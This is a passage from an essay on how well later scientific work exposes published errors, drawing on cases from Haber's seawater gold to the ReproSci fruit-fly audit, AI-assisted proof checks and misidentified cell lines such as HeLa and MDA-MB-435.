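BASF wanted to make ammonia, not to check the literature, and a process that made only a few drops was useless to it. The test was sensitive, since a working process would have kept producing ammonia for as long as the nitrogen lasted. Bosch could also attribute the failure to the finding, because he had identified the contaminant.

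After the First World War, Fritz Haber hoped to pay Germany's reparations with gold extracted from seawater. An 1878 article had put the concentration at 65 micrograms per litre. His laboratory developed several extraction methods, one of which would have been profitable at that concentration, and his backers fitted out a laboratory on an ocean liner. At sea in 1923, he found less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he expected. Years of work had relied on the 1878 figure without revealing the error, because chemists can develop a way to extract gold without knowing how much of it the sea contains. Haber discovered the error when he needed the gold itself, 45 years after the article appeared.

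Cold fusion is the best-known modern example of quick correction. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple electrical cell. Von Hippel writes that within six months, critics had pointed out inconsistencies in the results, several laboratories had reported failing to reproduce them, and the US Department of Energy had said it would not support further work. *When Scientists Sin*, in Scientific American, reports the physicist David Goodstein's view that Fleischmann and Pons had most likely deceived themselves rather than committed fraud.

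Supporters of cold fusion blamed the failed replications on poor technique, such as not getting enough deuterium into the metal. Physicists could challenge the original claim without settling that dispute. Ordinary fusion that produced so much heat should also have released enough neutrons to endanger anyone nearby, but Fleischmann and Pons were in good health.

But cold fusion is weaker evidence for the everyday claim than it seems. Most of the researchers who tried it in 1989 wanted to know whether the effect existed, and hardly anyone was yet using it for something else. Many no doubt hoped to use it later, but their work was mostly dedicated replication, which happened fast because the claim was sensational and the apparatus was cheap.

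Von Hippel attributes such quick corrections to practical applications and to chemists' close control over their experiments. A reader of his essay objected that medicine is also a natural science and is notoriously slow to correct itself. The difference is probably that doctors have less control. Many patients recover without treatment and others die despite good treatment, so a doctor who uses a worthless drug sees much the same mixture of outcomes as a doctor who uses a mildly helpful one.

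### A structure that a rival overturned

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, told Peterson and Panofsky that they had few problems with reproducibility. One said researchers can check a structure against chemical and sequence data. Another saw no point in repeating published work that had good statistics because he had "zero expectation" of finding anything different.

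Yet one of the field's most prominent errors lasted five years. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang of the Scripps Research Institute published in *Science* the structure of MsbA, a protein that pumps molecules across bacterial membranes. The structure attracted wide interest because related pumps help cancer cells expel drugs. In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published the structure of a similar bacterial pump, and the two structures were inconsistent. Chang rechecked his data and found that an in-house program had swapped two columns of numbers, which inverted the structure. He had also used the program for other proteins, and he and his colleagues retracted five papers.

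Hundreds of papers had cited the 2001 structure by then. Some researchers had obtained biochemical results that contradicted it, but they had struggled to publish those results, according to a December 2006 report in *Science* on the retractions. Reviewers had such a strong prior in favor of the crystal structure that they blamed the conflict on the biochemistry. This was reasonable, since a crystal structure is usually the better evidence.

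Chang's own later structures did not reveal the error, because they came from the same program. This is a *shared error*, a mistake common to a finding and the work built on it, so that the two agree. Dawson and Locher exposed it because they had their own data and software. But they were studying a different protein and did not need Chang's structure to be right. Competition corrected the error here because two groups happened to be interested in closely related pumps.

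### When later studies share the flaw

A repetition that uses the original method will also reproduce its artefacts. Allchin describes a laboratory that repeated the experiment behind a claimed new compound in cells and got the same signal as the original team. It then ran one more control and traced the signal to labelled iodine that the original team had not rinsed away. If the laboratory had stopped at the repetition, it would have appeared to confirm the compound. Similarly, laboratories that unknowingly share a mislabelled cell line can agree with one another for years.

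Research on the gene region 5-HTTLPR shows how a whole literature can share a weak method. The region comes in a short and a long version and affects how much the body makes of a protein that carries serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* that, among 847 young New Zealanders, stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. Hundreds of studies followed on the region's links to depression, anxiety and the brain's response to threat.

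Most of these studies were too small to detect the effect of a single common gene variant, which is usually tiny for conditions like depression. A study of 400 people has only about a 10% chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait, and a 5% chance of a false positive if the variant has no effect. A failure is therefore almost as likely when the effect is real (90%) as when it is not (95%). Someone who gave the effect a 50% chance of being real would lower that to 49% after one failure and raise it to 67% after one success. The increase would be smaller if the researchers could try several measures of stress and depression until one worked.

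In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found no sign that the gene changed the effect of stress. Two years later another team pooled 54 studies and concluded that it did. Defenders of the finding argued that the failures to replicate it came mainly from studies that had measured stress with brief questionnaires instead of interviews, so the dispute was now about whether those studies had been done competently.

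Richard Border and colleagues (2019) then tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, including this one, in samples of up to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the genes affected depression as earlier studies had proposed, either alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than genes chosen without a theory linking them to it. A study of hundreds of thousands of people will almost never miss an effect that explains 0.1% of the variation, so this time the failure to find a clear effect was evidence against the earlier claims.

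Border's team relied on large genetic databases that others had assembled for general use, so downstream work helped indirectly by producing better data. But the study was a deliberate check on old claims, 16 years after the *Science* paper.

### Why failed variations count for so little

Researchers who build on a finding usually change the population, the measure or the setting, so each use is at best a conceptual replication. Pashler and Harris argued in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?* (2012) that when such a variation works, people take it as support for the original claim and as a sign that the claim is general, but when it fails, they conclude that they strayed too far from the original procedure. Since the failure then seems to be about their own experiment, they have little reason to publish it or even gossip about it.

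Hearing only about successful variations can make a false claim look well supported. Suppose that a variation succeeds 50% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Twenty laboratories try variations on a false claim, and two of them succeed. Each success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five, so a reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim and hears only about the successes ends up 96% confident. Counting the 18 failures as well would bring that reader's confidence below 0.1%.

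Biochemists did something similar when studying how cells store energy. According to Allchin, they looked for nearly twenty years for "high-energy intermediate" compounds that do not exist, and announced sixteen of them. When a candidate turned out to be something else, they took this as evidence against that molecule but not against the theory that such a molecule existed. They gave up the theory only after finding another explanation for each piece of evidence in its favour.

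Discounting a failed variation is sometimes reasonable. A claim about adults may well not hold for children, and a new measure may be a bad one. But researchers who discount failures for these reasons should discount successful variations too, because a study too different to count against a claim is also a poor test of it. Much of the reason for direct replication is that it makes failures harder to excuse this way.

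### Proofs that assume a claim

Later work may be most likely to expose a false claim in mathematics, because a proof that uses one should eventually lead to a contradiction. The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how long that can take. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. There are faster methods, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, so the work always grows exponentially.

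For about 25 years computer scientists used the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. If the hypothesis is true, the time this takes must also grow exponentially with the number of points.

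In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* above zero. An internal model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input.

Nobody had published the hypothesis as an established finding, so its refutation did not correct a published error. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had said that researchers could not be completely confident in a stronger version and similar assumptions, although he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. The refutation still shows why many later results can rest on a claim without providing any evidence for it.

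A proof that a problem is hard if the hypothesis is true is just as valid if the hypothesis is false. Such a proof is equally likely to fail in either case, as in the last row of the table above, so even a thousand of them would not have changed the odds that the hypothesis is true. The proofs did create new ways to refute the hypothesis, since a fast enough method for any of the problems would have shown it to be false. But someone had to look for such a method, and a proof that none exists if the hypothesis is true is a reason to work on something else.

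Practical computing would not have revealed the problem either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates that even the version of OpenAI's method with the best theoretical speed does no better than trying every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so programmers could have treated 3-SAT as exponentially hard forever without meeting a formula on which this method did better.

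Researchers checked the refutation much more directly than they had ever checked the hypothesis. Both companies wrote versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI also asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and verify its proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, according to Xu Yue (2026) in China Science Daily. Others looked for simpler arguments, and Cook (2026) described one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

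The proofs that assumed the hypothesis are still valid, but as Szeider points out, they start from a false premise. Fortnow adds that their conclusions may still be true, and somebody will have to use other methods to find out which ones are.

Empirical researchers often use findings in this way too. A health economist may use a published trial's estimate of a drug's benefit to calculate whether a hospital should buy the drug. The calculation will produce an answer even if the estimate is wrong, so it does not test the estimate, and neither would ten more calculations that use the same figure.

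## How much of a literature later work has checked

An *untested claim* is a published claim that no later work has confirmed or contradicted. If Hull was right that scientists soon discover errors in the claims their own work depends on, an active field should leave few important claims untested. Checking this requires going through a whole literature claim by claim, which few people have the patience to do.

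### Fifty years of fruit-fly immunology

Biologists at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, led such an audit, called ReproSci, of research on how fruit flies fight infection. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility* (Lemaitre, Popelka and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One researcher read 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011, including nearly all the major ones in the field, and extracted 1,006 major claims. She and a senior colleague then compared each claim with the later literature. They asked only whether the claim had held up, so they accepted conceptual replications as well as direct ones.

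Some false claims had not lasted long. A 1997 paper reported that a gene called *18-wheeler* helps flies sense bacteria, but in 2002 other biologists showed that the gene affects immunity only indirectly, because flies without it develop badly. Nobody had followed up other claims, such as a 2006 paper's report that a protein called GNBP1 digests a component of bacterial cell walls. When the ReproSci team tested the protein, they found no such activity. Impurities in the original preparation may explain the earlier result.

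The two columns below differ because the team and several other laboratories ran experiments on 45 of the untested claims.

| Status of the claim | Before the project's experiments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 603 (60%) | 610 (61%) |
| Partly verified, or mixed evidence | 87 (9%) | 87 (9%) |
| Challenged | 31 (3%) | 69 (7%) |
| Untested | 285 (28%) | 240 (24%) |

The first column supports the everyday claim. Later work had tested about 72% of the major claims and upheld 95% of those with clear results. Independent laboratories had supplied nearly all of the confirmations. The team told reviewers that many of the older claims are now common knowledge, which laboratories in the field verify routinely. But the team did not record whether each confirming study was designed to check the claim or confirmed it in the course of other work, so the 72% cannot all be credited to downstream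 use.

Conditions in fruit-fly immunology also favour self-correction. The community is small and shares its flies and reagents freely, its genetic tools are powerful, and few companies have a stake in the results.

### What 38 failures in 45 tests mean

Of the 45 claims that the project tested, 38 (84%) failed. This rate can't be extended to the untested claims, because the team did not choose the 45 at random. They picked 31 because they already doubted them, and all 31 failed. According to the study's revised version, *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, a claim counted as suspicious if the host laboratory had already tried and failed to confirm it, if people disputed it at meetings, or if it had appeared in a high-ranked journal and then had no follow-up.

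The team chose the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of them failed. This is a better guide to the rest, but the sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 23% to 77%.

Lemaitre and colleagues used these results to estimate how many errors the literature contains. Of the 240 still untested claims, they judged that 111 fit current knowledge and 22 conflict with it, and they could not classify the other 107. If the 22 and half of the 107 are false, adding the 69 challenged claims gives about 144 false claims, or 14% of the total.

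Published work had exposed 31 of those 144 before the project began, only about one in five. The share would be 27% if the failure rate among the 107 were 23%, and 18% if it were 77%. Later work upheld 95% of the claims on which it gave a clear verdict, yet it probably missed most of the errors. Because most claims in this field were right to begin with, a high rate of verification is a poor guide to how many of the false ones get caught.

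Researchers had privately noticed many of the errors that had not come out in print. Many of the suspicious claims had earned their reputation through informal reports from people who could not reproduce them. According to the project's website, ReproSci's *Fly immunity*, experts generally know which claims are wrong, while newcomers may waste time building on them. If insiders had already detected all 31 errors among the suspicious claims, then researchers had caught about 43% of the false claims, in print or in private. That estimate is generous, since some of the 31 may have aroused suspicion only because a prominent journal had published them and no one had followed them up.

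### Prestige and attention

Whether anyone tests a claim depends partly on who made it. Later work left untested 32% of the claims from laboratory heads who worked in the field only briefly, compared with 19% of the claims from those who stayed. Claims in low-ranking journals were also more likely to go untested than claims in prominent ones. The untested share was lowest for papers from 1992 to 2001, when many laboratories worked on the same few questions. This fits the suggestion that findings with many interested users get the most checking.

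More surprisingly, prestige seemed to be associated with error. After adjusting for other factors, Lemaitre and colleagues found that the odds of being challenged were 3.7 times as high for claims from top-50 universities as for those from unranked institutions, which include research institutes such as France's CNRS. For claims in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, which they call "trophy journals", the odds were 1.8 times those for low-ranking journals, but the range of uncertainty included no difference.

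Reviewers at eLife, the journal that published the study, asked whether the project's own choices had produced these patterns. The team reran the analysis with the 45 tested claims put back in the untested category. The ratio for top universities fell to 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 3.9, and the ratio for trophy journals fell to 1.1. Only 28 challenged claims remained in this analysis, too few to confirm or rule out a real pattern. Prominent journals published 26 of the 31 suspicious claims, but nobody knows how many errors the team would have found by searching obscure journals equally hard.

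### How far to trust the verdicts

The reviewers' most important criticism concerns the verified claims. One reviewer noted that the literature upheld most of the claims it tested, while the project's own experiments upheld only 16%. The gap may exist because the project chose suspicious claims to test. But fruit-fly researchers may also tend to get results that agree with earlier ones, or to publish mainly those that do. Testing a random sample of claims, including supposedly verified ones, would show which explanation is right, but the project did not do this. The team added confirmation bias to their discussion but still think most of the verified claims are solid. They also point out that they did not take papers at face value. For example, they classed a claim about how the enzyme Duox kills microbes as challenged, although the original paper has more than 600 citations.

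The verdicts also depend on the judgment of two people. The team did not register their analysis in advance and did not record how often the two disagreed. The senior assessor, Bruno Lemaitre, co-authored 44 of the 400 papers.

The laboratory tests have weaknesses too. A reviewer of *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity* (Westlake and colleagues, 2025), which describes the tests, objected that the samples were generally small and that many experiments lacked statistical analysis. Nearly all the conclusions are negative, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Another reviewer found that the team had contradicted a claim the original paper never made. That paper reported that a receptor helps cells bind bacteria, but the team tested whether it helps cells swallow them. Some of the 38 failures may therefore be the team's own mistakes.

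Comments from researchers in the field led the team to change the status of only three claims. But the team report that many laboratory heads were reluctant to re-examine old cases or had no interest in doing so. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

Both sides of the dispute over self-correction can cite the study, and its publicity has already supported each side. O'Grady (2025) presented the results favorably in *Science*, in *Majority of fruit fly immunity studies can be replicated, huge analysis finds*. In its own announcement, *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, EPFL called the findings consistent with other reproducibility studies and mentioned a cancer project in which nearly half of the claims failed. That comparison is misleading because the cancer project repeated experiments, while ReproSci relied mostly on later papers,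 and because Lemaitre and colleagues report a higher success rate than earlier assessments found.

Defenders of self-correction can fairly say that later work verified most of the claims. But 38 of the 69 known errors (55%) had not been reported in the published literature until somebody went looking for them. This second result is more relevant to whether dedicated checking is worth paying for, because those errors would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

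### Whether more time would help

Later work may never reach the remaining untested claims. In their 2012 paper, Pashler and Harris, the psychologists whose estimate of false positives Ioannidis used, looked at a small sample of replication attempts. The median attempt came four years after the original study, and only about 10% came after more than ten years. Researchers tend to replicate what is still topical, and if they don't try early, they usually never do.

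The newest papers in the ReproSci audit were 14 years old when the team finished its assessment. If fruit-fly research follows the same pattern, most of its untested claims are past the age when a deliberate check was most likely. Downstream use could still test them, since an old result may suddenly become useful, as the 1878 figure for gold in seawater did for Haber. But nobody can predict when that will happen, so downstream use is a poor way to meet the speed condition.

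Fraud cases also offer evidence about who catches errors. The psychologists Wolfgang Stroebe, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears examined 40 known cases in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012). As in Stapel's case, most came to light through whistleblowers with inside information rather than through peer review or replication.

This is evidence against the idea that failed uses expose fraud, but it is weaker evidence about whether they expose false findings. Failing to reproduce a result does not prove that anyone invented it, whereas an assistant who has seen the empty data files has proof. Other scientists might have stopped relying on a fraudulent finding years before anyone learned that it was fraudulent. An invented result can also happen to be true, in which case no later use of it will fail. The sample was one of convenience and could include only frauds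 that somebody had exposed.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

Mathematics can be checked more strictly than biology, because a computer can verify every step of a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced such a check of the classification of finite simple groups, widely considered the longest proof humans have written. A *group* is a collection of symmetries in which any two combine to give another in the collection, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. *Simple groups* are those that don't break down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

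For decades, other mathematicians have often proved results about all finite groups by reducing the problem to simple groups and then going through the list. Like the proofs that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these proofs are rarely a test of what they assume.

The proof had already turned out to have one large gap. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, declared the classification complete in 1983, believing that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with a class known as the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher, a specialist, later read Mason's unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages and found that it was incomplete. He and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof that took another 1,221 pages (Huxiu, 2026). People who only used the classification could not have discovered the gap, because no group was missing from the list.

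For the 2026 audit, Axiom's mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in the language Lean in 24 days and produced about 43 million lines of code. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables, and conditions an author had forgotten to state. But 34 departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages, were serious enough to need resolving.

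Human readers had probably dealt with many of the minor errors without thinking about it. Han Yangmei (2026), in China Science Daily, describes a separate project, led from Tsinghua University, that has put four major theorems leading to the classification into a form that computers can check. Its system reconciled conflicting definitions in two classic sources and found wrong symbols and subscripts, which mathematicians tend to correct in their heads. Some readers also report the errors they find. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, which covers a newer version of the proof, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank 18 people by name for finding errors. So use corrects mathematics when the users work through the argument themselves.

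The most substantial problem Axiom found was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. According to Huxiu, a proof that John Walter published in 1986 relies on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). The flawed argument stood for 40 years even though this group belongs to one of the best-known families of simple groups and is relatively small. It has 58,800 elements, while the largest of the exceptional groups on the list has about 8 × 10⁵³.

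The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to replace the faulty step with a new result, which they proved using a theory Solomon published in 1976. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used the new result in the complete formal proof.

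Using the theorem could never have exposed Walter's error, because a true theorem gives correct answers even if its proof is flawed. A defender of self-correction can point out that the list was right all along and that relying on it did no harm, which is a real success for the mathematicians who compiled it.

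## Misidentified cell lines and the limits of use as a check

A *cell line* is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory long after the donor's tissue sample is gone. Biologists freeze some of the cells and pass others on to colleagues, so hundreds of laboratories can experiment on the descendants of a single tumour. The label on the flask gives the cells' origin, for example a woman's breast cancer. That origin is a scientific finding, and thousands of researchers rely on some of these findings. Some false labels have still lasted for half a century, which suggests that heavy use is not enough to expose errors.

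### How one line replaces another

HeLa, the first human cell line, came from cervical cancer cells that doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks, an African American woman. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026), early stocks often travelled between laboratories in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. HeLa cells divide unusually fast and grow well in many media, so a stray HeLa cell can take over another culture.

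Suppose one HeLa cell gets into a flask of a million slower-growing cells, perhaps on a shared pipette. If HeLa cells divide every day and the others every two days, the ratio of HeLa cells to the others doubles every two days. The two kinds are equally common after about 20 such doublings, or 40 days. After 80 days there are about a million HeLa cells for every cell of the original line, but the flask is still labeled with the original line's name.

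Experiments on mislabeled HeLa cells still work because HeLa cells are living human cells. A biologist who tests a drug on "breast cancer" cells that are really HeLa still gets a curve showing how many cells die at each dose. Other laboratories using cells from the same stock will get a similar curve because they have the same wrong cells. Since such experiments are about as likely to succeed with the wrong cells as with the right ones, even many successes are no evidence that the label is correct. The wrong cells may even do better, since cells that take over a culture tend to be easy to grow.

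### Gartler's enzymes and Nelson-Rees's lists

The geneticist Stanley Gartler discovered the problem while trying to study human genetics in cultured cells. In 1965, according to UW Medicine, he collected 18 lines that he believed were independent and checked which forms of certain enzymes they carried. All 18 had the A form of the enzyme G6PD. Nardone (2006), in *Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines*, writes that only African Americans have this form, and only about 30% of them. Even if all 18 donors had been African American, the chance that all of them had it would be 0.3¹⁸, or about 4 in 10 billion. Gartler concluded that the lines were HeLa.

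Gartler's project was a very good implicit test of the cell lines' labels, because it needed cells from genetically different people and a false label ruined it. Most other users only needed cells that grew.

Gartler presented his results at a conference in 1966, where reactions ranged from disbelief to acceptance. He published a fuller account in *Nature*, *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines* (Gartler, 1968). HeLa contamination also explained why many scientists had suddenly managed to establish human cell lines after HeLa, even though this was difficult then and still is, as John Masters notes in the Society for In Vitro Biology's *Walter Nelson-Rees wins Lifetime Achievement Award*.

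Walter Nelson-Rees, who helped run a government-funded cell bank in Oakland, California, took up the search. A new staining method let him recognise several abnormal chromosomes found only in HeLa. He later recalled that his first 25 reports caused no stir. In June 1974 he published in *Science* a study of 20 cultures, nine of which had HeLa's chromosomes and enzyme. Two of the nine were supposedly breast cancer lines that many laboratories were using. *HeLa Cultures Defined* (Nelson-Rees and Flandermeyer, 1976) added 11 more lines, and Nelson-Rees eventually found HeLa's chromosomes in over 40.

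Some scientists accepted the news and warned everyone to whom they had sent cells. Others resisted, especially those whose own lines he had named, and in 1981 *Nature* accused him of vigilantism. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) gave some evidence that the problem had limits, reporting that 169 of 192 tumour lines had the B form of G6PD and so could not be HeLa. But the other 23 had the A form, and only three of those came from Black donors.

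Nelson-Rees met the publicity condition about as well as anyone could by publishing repeatedly in *Science*, but many researchers did not act on his findings. Nardone cites a search by Masters that found 556 papers from 2000 to 2004 using KB, a line supposedly from a mouth cancer, and 470 using HEp-2. Both lines had been on record as HeLa for decades. In a 2004 survey of 483 people who worked with cell cultures, only a third said they tested the identity of their cells, and 9% were unknowingly using HeLa under another name.

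### Matching cells to a donor

Enzymes could show that two lines were different, but many people share the same forms. DNA profiling removed most of that ambiguity. The standard method examines *short tandem repeats* (STRs), places in the genome where a short sequence of DNA letters occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats varies from person to person. The test works as follows:

1. A technician extracts DNA from the cells and copies a set of these places many times over.
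2. A machine sorts the copies by length, accurately enough to show how many repeats each contains.
3. Each place gives one or two numbers, since a person inherits one copy from each parent and the two may be the same.
4. The technician compares the full list of numbers with a reference profile, ideally from the donor.

A common way to measure the match is to double the number of values that the two profiles share, then divide by the total number of values in both. Laboratories generally treat profiles that match by more than 80% as coming from the same donor. They don't require 100% because cells lose and gain bits of DNA as they grow.

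The test identifies which person cells came from but not which tissue, so it cannot distinguish a patient's liver cells from the same patient's skin cells. The usual human version also does not detect mouse cells. The test also requires a reference profile for comparison, and the June 2026 release of the cell line database Cellosaurus (2026) has STR profiles for only 10,073 of its 168,970 lines.

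### A breast cancer line that came from a melanoma

The cell line MDA-MB-435 kept a false label long after there was good evidence against it. Researchers at the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston put cells from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer into culture in January 1976. The resulting line grew quickly and spread within laboratory mice, which made it a popular model of how breast cancer spreads. In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute added the line to its 60-line panel for screening cancer drugs.

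The cells' fast growth was probably a result of the contamination. *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435* (Korch, Hall and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 1982 deposit record in which the line's originator noted that the cells had resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped kind emerged. Korch and colleagues think this was another line taking over. The contamination may therefore have made the cells more useful to people who wanted a fast-growing tumour.

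Doubts arose in 2000, when a survey of gene activity across the 60 lines showed that MDA-MB-435 resembled melanoma, a skin cancer. The survey had a broader purpose, so this is another error found through downstream use, but only after some two decades of experiments had missed it. DNA tests then showed that the line came from the same donor as M14, a melanoma line from a man treated in Los Angeles.

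Defenders replied that MDA-MB-435 could make proteins typical of breast tissue, and that cancer cells sometimes switch on genes normally active in other tissues. A 2009 letter raised a better objection. M14's donor was a man, but the cells had two X chromosomes and apparently no Y, so perhaps M14 was the misidentified line and both lines came from the woman in Houston.

Korch and colleagues settled this with frozen samples that a cancer institute in California had kept. The samples were serum that the melanoma patient had given in 1973 and two vials of M14 dated 2 December 1975, seven weeks before anyone put MDA-MB-435 into culture. Some of the results appear below, including those for a marker that shows X and Y chromosomes.

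| Marker | Melanoma patient's serum | M14, frozen in 1975 | MDA-MB-435S, a variant of the breast line |
|---|---|---|---|
| D18S51 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 | 13, 17 |
| TH01 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| vWA | 16, 18 | 16, 18 | 16, 18 |
| D3S1358 | 14, 16 | 14, 16 | 14 |
| CSF1PO | 11 | 11 | 11, 12 |
| Sex marker | X, Y | X | X |

Over all 16 markers, the serum has 30 values, the supposed breast line has 24, and they share 23. The match is 2 × 23 / (30 + 24), or 85%. For M14 it is 93%. The Y chromosome appeared to be missing because the cells had lost all of it except a fragment attached to another chromosome. They had probably also duplicated their X.

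Of 221 papers published from 2013 to 2016 that named MDA-MB-435 in the title or abstract, 123 (56%) still described it as a breast line. Some of these researchers may have believed the 2009 letter, which had 159 citations by July 2017. But even the letter gave them reason to mention that the line's origin was in doubt.

Other users knew about the dispute and kept using the line. *Histone deacetylase activity mediates acquired resistance towards structurally diverse HSP90 inhibitors* (2017) reports both the reclassification and an STR test, and defends the line as a well-studied model of advanced cancer in general. An STR test against the line's usual profile cannot reveal this kind of error, because a match shows only that a laboratory has the same cells as everyone else.

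### Counting the papers

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), which scientists founded in 2012, keeps a public *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026). It has 608 entries, and for 560 of them no authentic cells are known to exist. The cells are actually HeLa in 145 cases, M14 in 18, and unknown in another 84.

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, used an earlier version, which listed 451 lines with no authentic stock, to estimate how much research was done on the wrong cells. For 255 of the lines, they found the paper that introduced the line and collected every paper that cited it, since people who cite such a paper have usually worked with the cells. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for all 451 names, dropping or narrowing the search when a name, such as WISH, brought up irrelevant papers.

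Together the searches found 32,755 papers. Horbach and Halffman read random samples and found that 6.5% were false hits, which would leave about 30,600. The true number is probably higher, because many papers name their cells only in the methods section, which neither search covered.

Other work had cited these papers more than 500,000 times, excluding self-citations. This is a much weaker measure of damage, because an author can mention a study in passing without relying on its results.

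The number of such papers was still growing, and 57% had appeared since 2000. The growth of biology as a whole does not explain all of the increase. Nardone describes an earlier analysis in which the number of papers using HeLa under false names increased about tenfold between 1969 and 2004, while the number of all cell culture papers increased only 2- to 2.5-fold.

Horbach and Halffman also picked three cases at random and looked at how later papers treated the lines once they had been exposed as misidentified. Two were supposed prostate cancer lines, ALVA-31 and JCA-1, both exposed in 2001. Of the 40 later papers that referred to them, five mentioned the problem. The third was a family of lines supposedly from the thymus, an organ of the immune system, but actually from a liver cancer. Of the 15 most recent papers citing the family's announcement, 13 had used the cells, and all of those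 presented the work as research on thymus cells.

### When the tissue does not matter

Many of these papers may still be right. Gartler pointed out in 1968 that some experiments would give the same result whatever the cells' origin. Masters concedes the same about studies of basic biochemistry, which use the cell only as a "bag" to hold the molecules.

Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence for this in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*. They examined 50 uses of lines on a somewhat broader list of problem cells. Thirteen involved a line that only some laboratories had contaminated, and most of those authors had bought theirs from a reliable supplier. Ten more involved a brain cancer line from an unknown patient who probably had the same type of cancer. Only about 10 of the 50 needed a closer look to see whether the error affected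 the conclusions.

One in five of the papers that Horbach and Halffman found would still be about 6,500. The real share could be higher, because the researchers in Babic's sample had looked up their cells in a database that displays warnings. But the defence is right about a great deal of research, and this weakens the argument from use, because an experiment that gives the same answer with any human cells cannot reveal that the cells are the wrong ones.

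The defence fails when the conclusion is about a particular tissue. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* (2009) describes tests of six widely used lines of adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer that usually starts in the salivary glands. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, one was from a mouse and one was from a rat. Results from these lines therefore can't be trusted to show how this cancer differs from others.

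Even a mix-up between two cancers of the same organ can matter. ALVA-31 turned out to be PC-3, an older prostate cancer line. One team had repeated its ALVA-31 work in PC-3 to make sure the result was not peculiar to ALVA-31, and so had compared the cells with themselves.

### What has reduced the problem

Journals and funders began to demand checks on cell identity. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health tightened its guidelines on authenticating cell lines, and, as Rood reported in *Know Thy Cells*, the *Nature* journals started asking authors to check their cells against a list of misidentified lines. The *International Journal of Cancer* went further and required proof that the cells had been tested. *Cell line authentication: a necessity for reproducible biomedical research* (Souren et al., 2022) covers three years of this policy, including 747 manuscripts and 4,138 human cell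 lines. About 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid authentication documents. The checks found 216 misidentified lines (5.2%) before peer review.

A cheaper measure is to make authors look up their cell lines in a database. The database issues a *research resource identifier*, a unique code for a cell line or other material, and warns users about false lines. Babic and colleagues used software to extract cell line names from about 150,000 papers and found that 8.7% of the names were on the list of problem lines. In 634 papers that gave identifiers, the figure was 3.3%. Other papers in the same journals were no better than average, so strict editors do not explain the gap. Careful authors might explain it, since they may be more likely both to supply identifiers and to avoid bad lines. Authors who saw the warning may also have left out experiments that used the false lines.

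The trend over time supports the same conclusion. The share of problem lines rose from 1997 to 2012 and fell from 2013 to 2018, though both trends were fairly weak. ICLAC began in 2012, and experts published a testing standard that same year.

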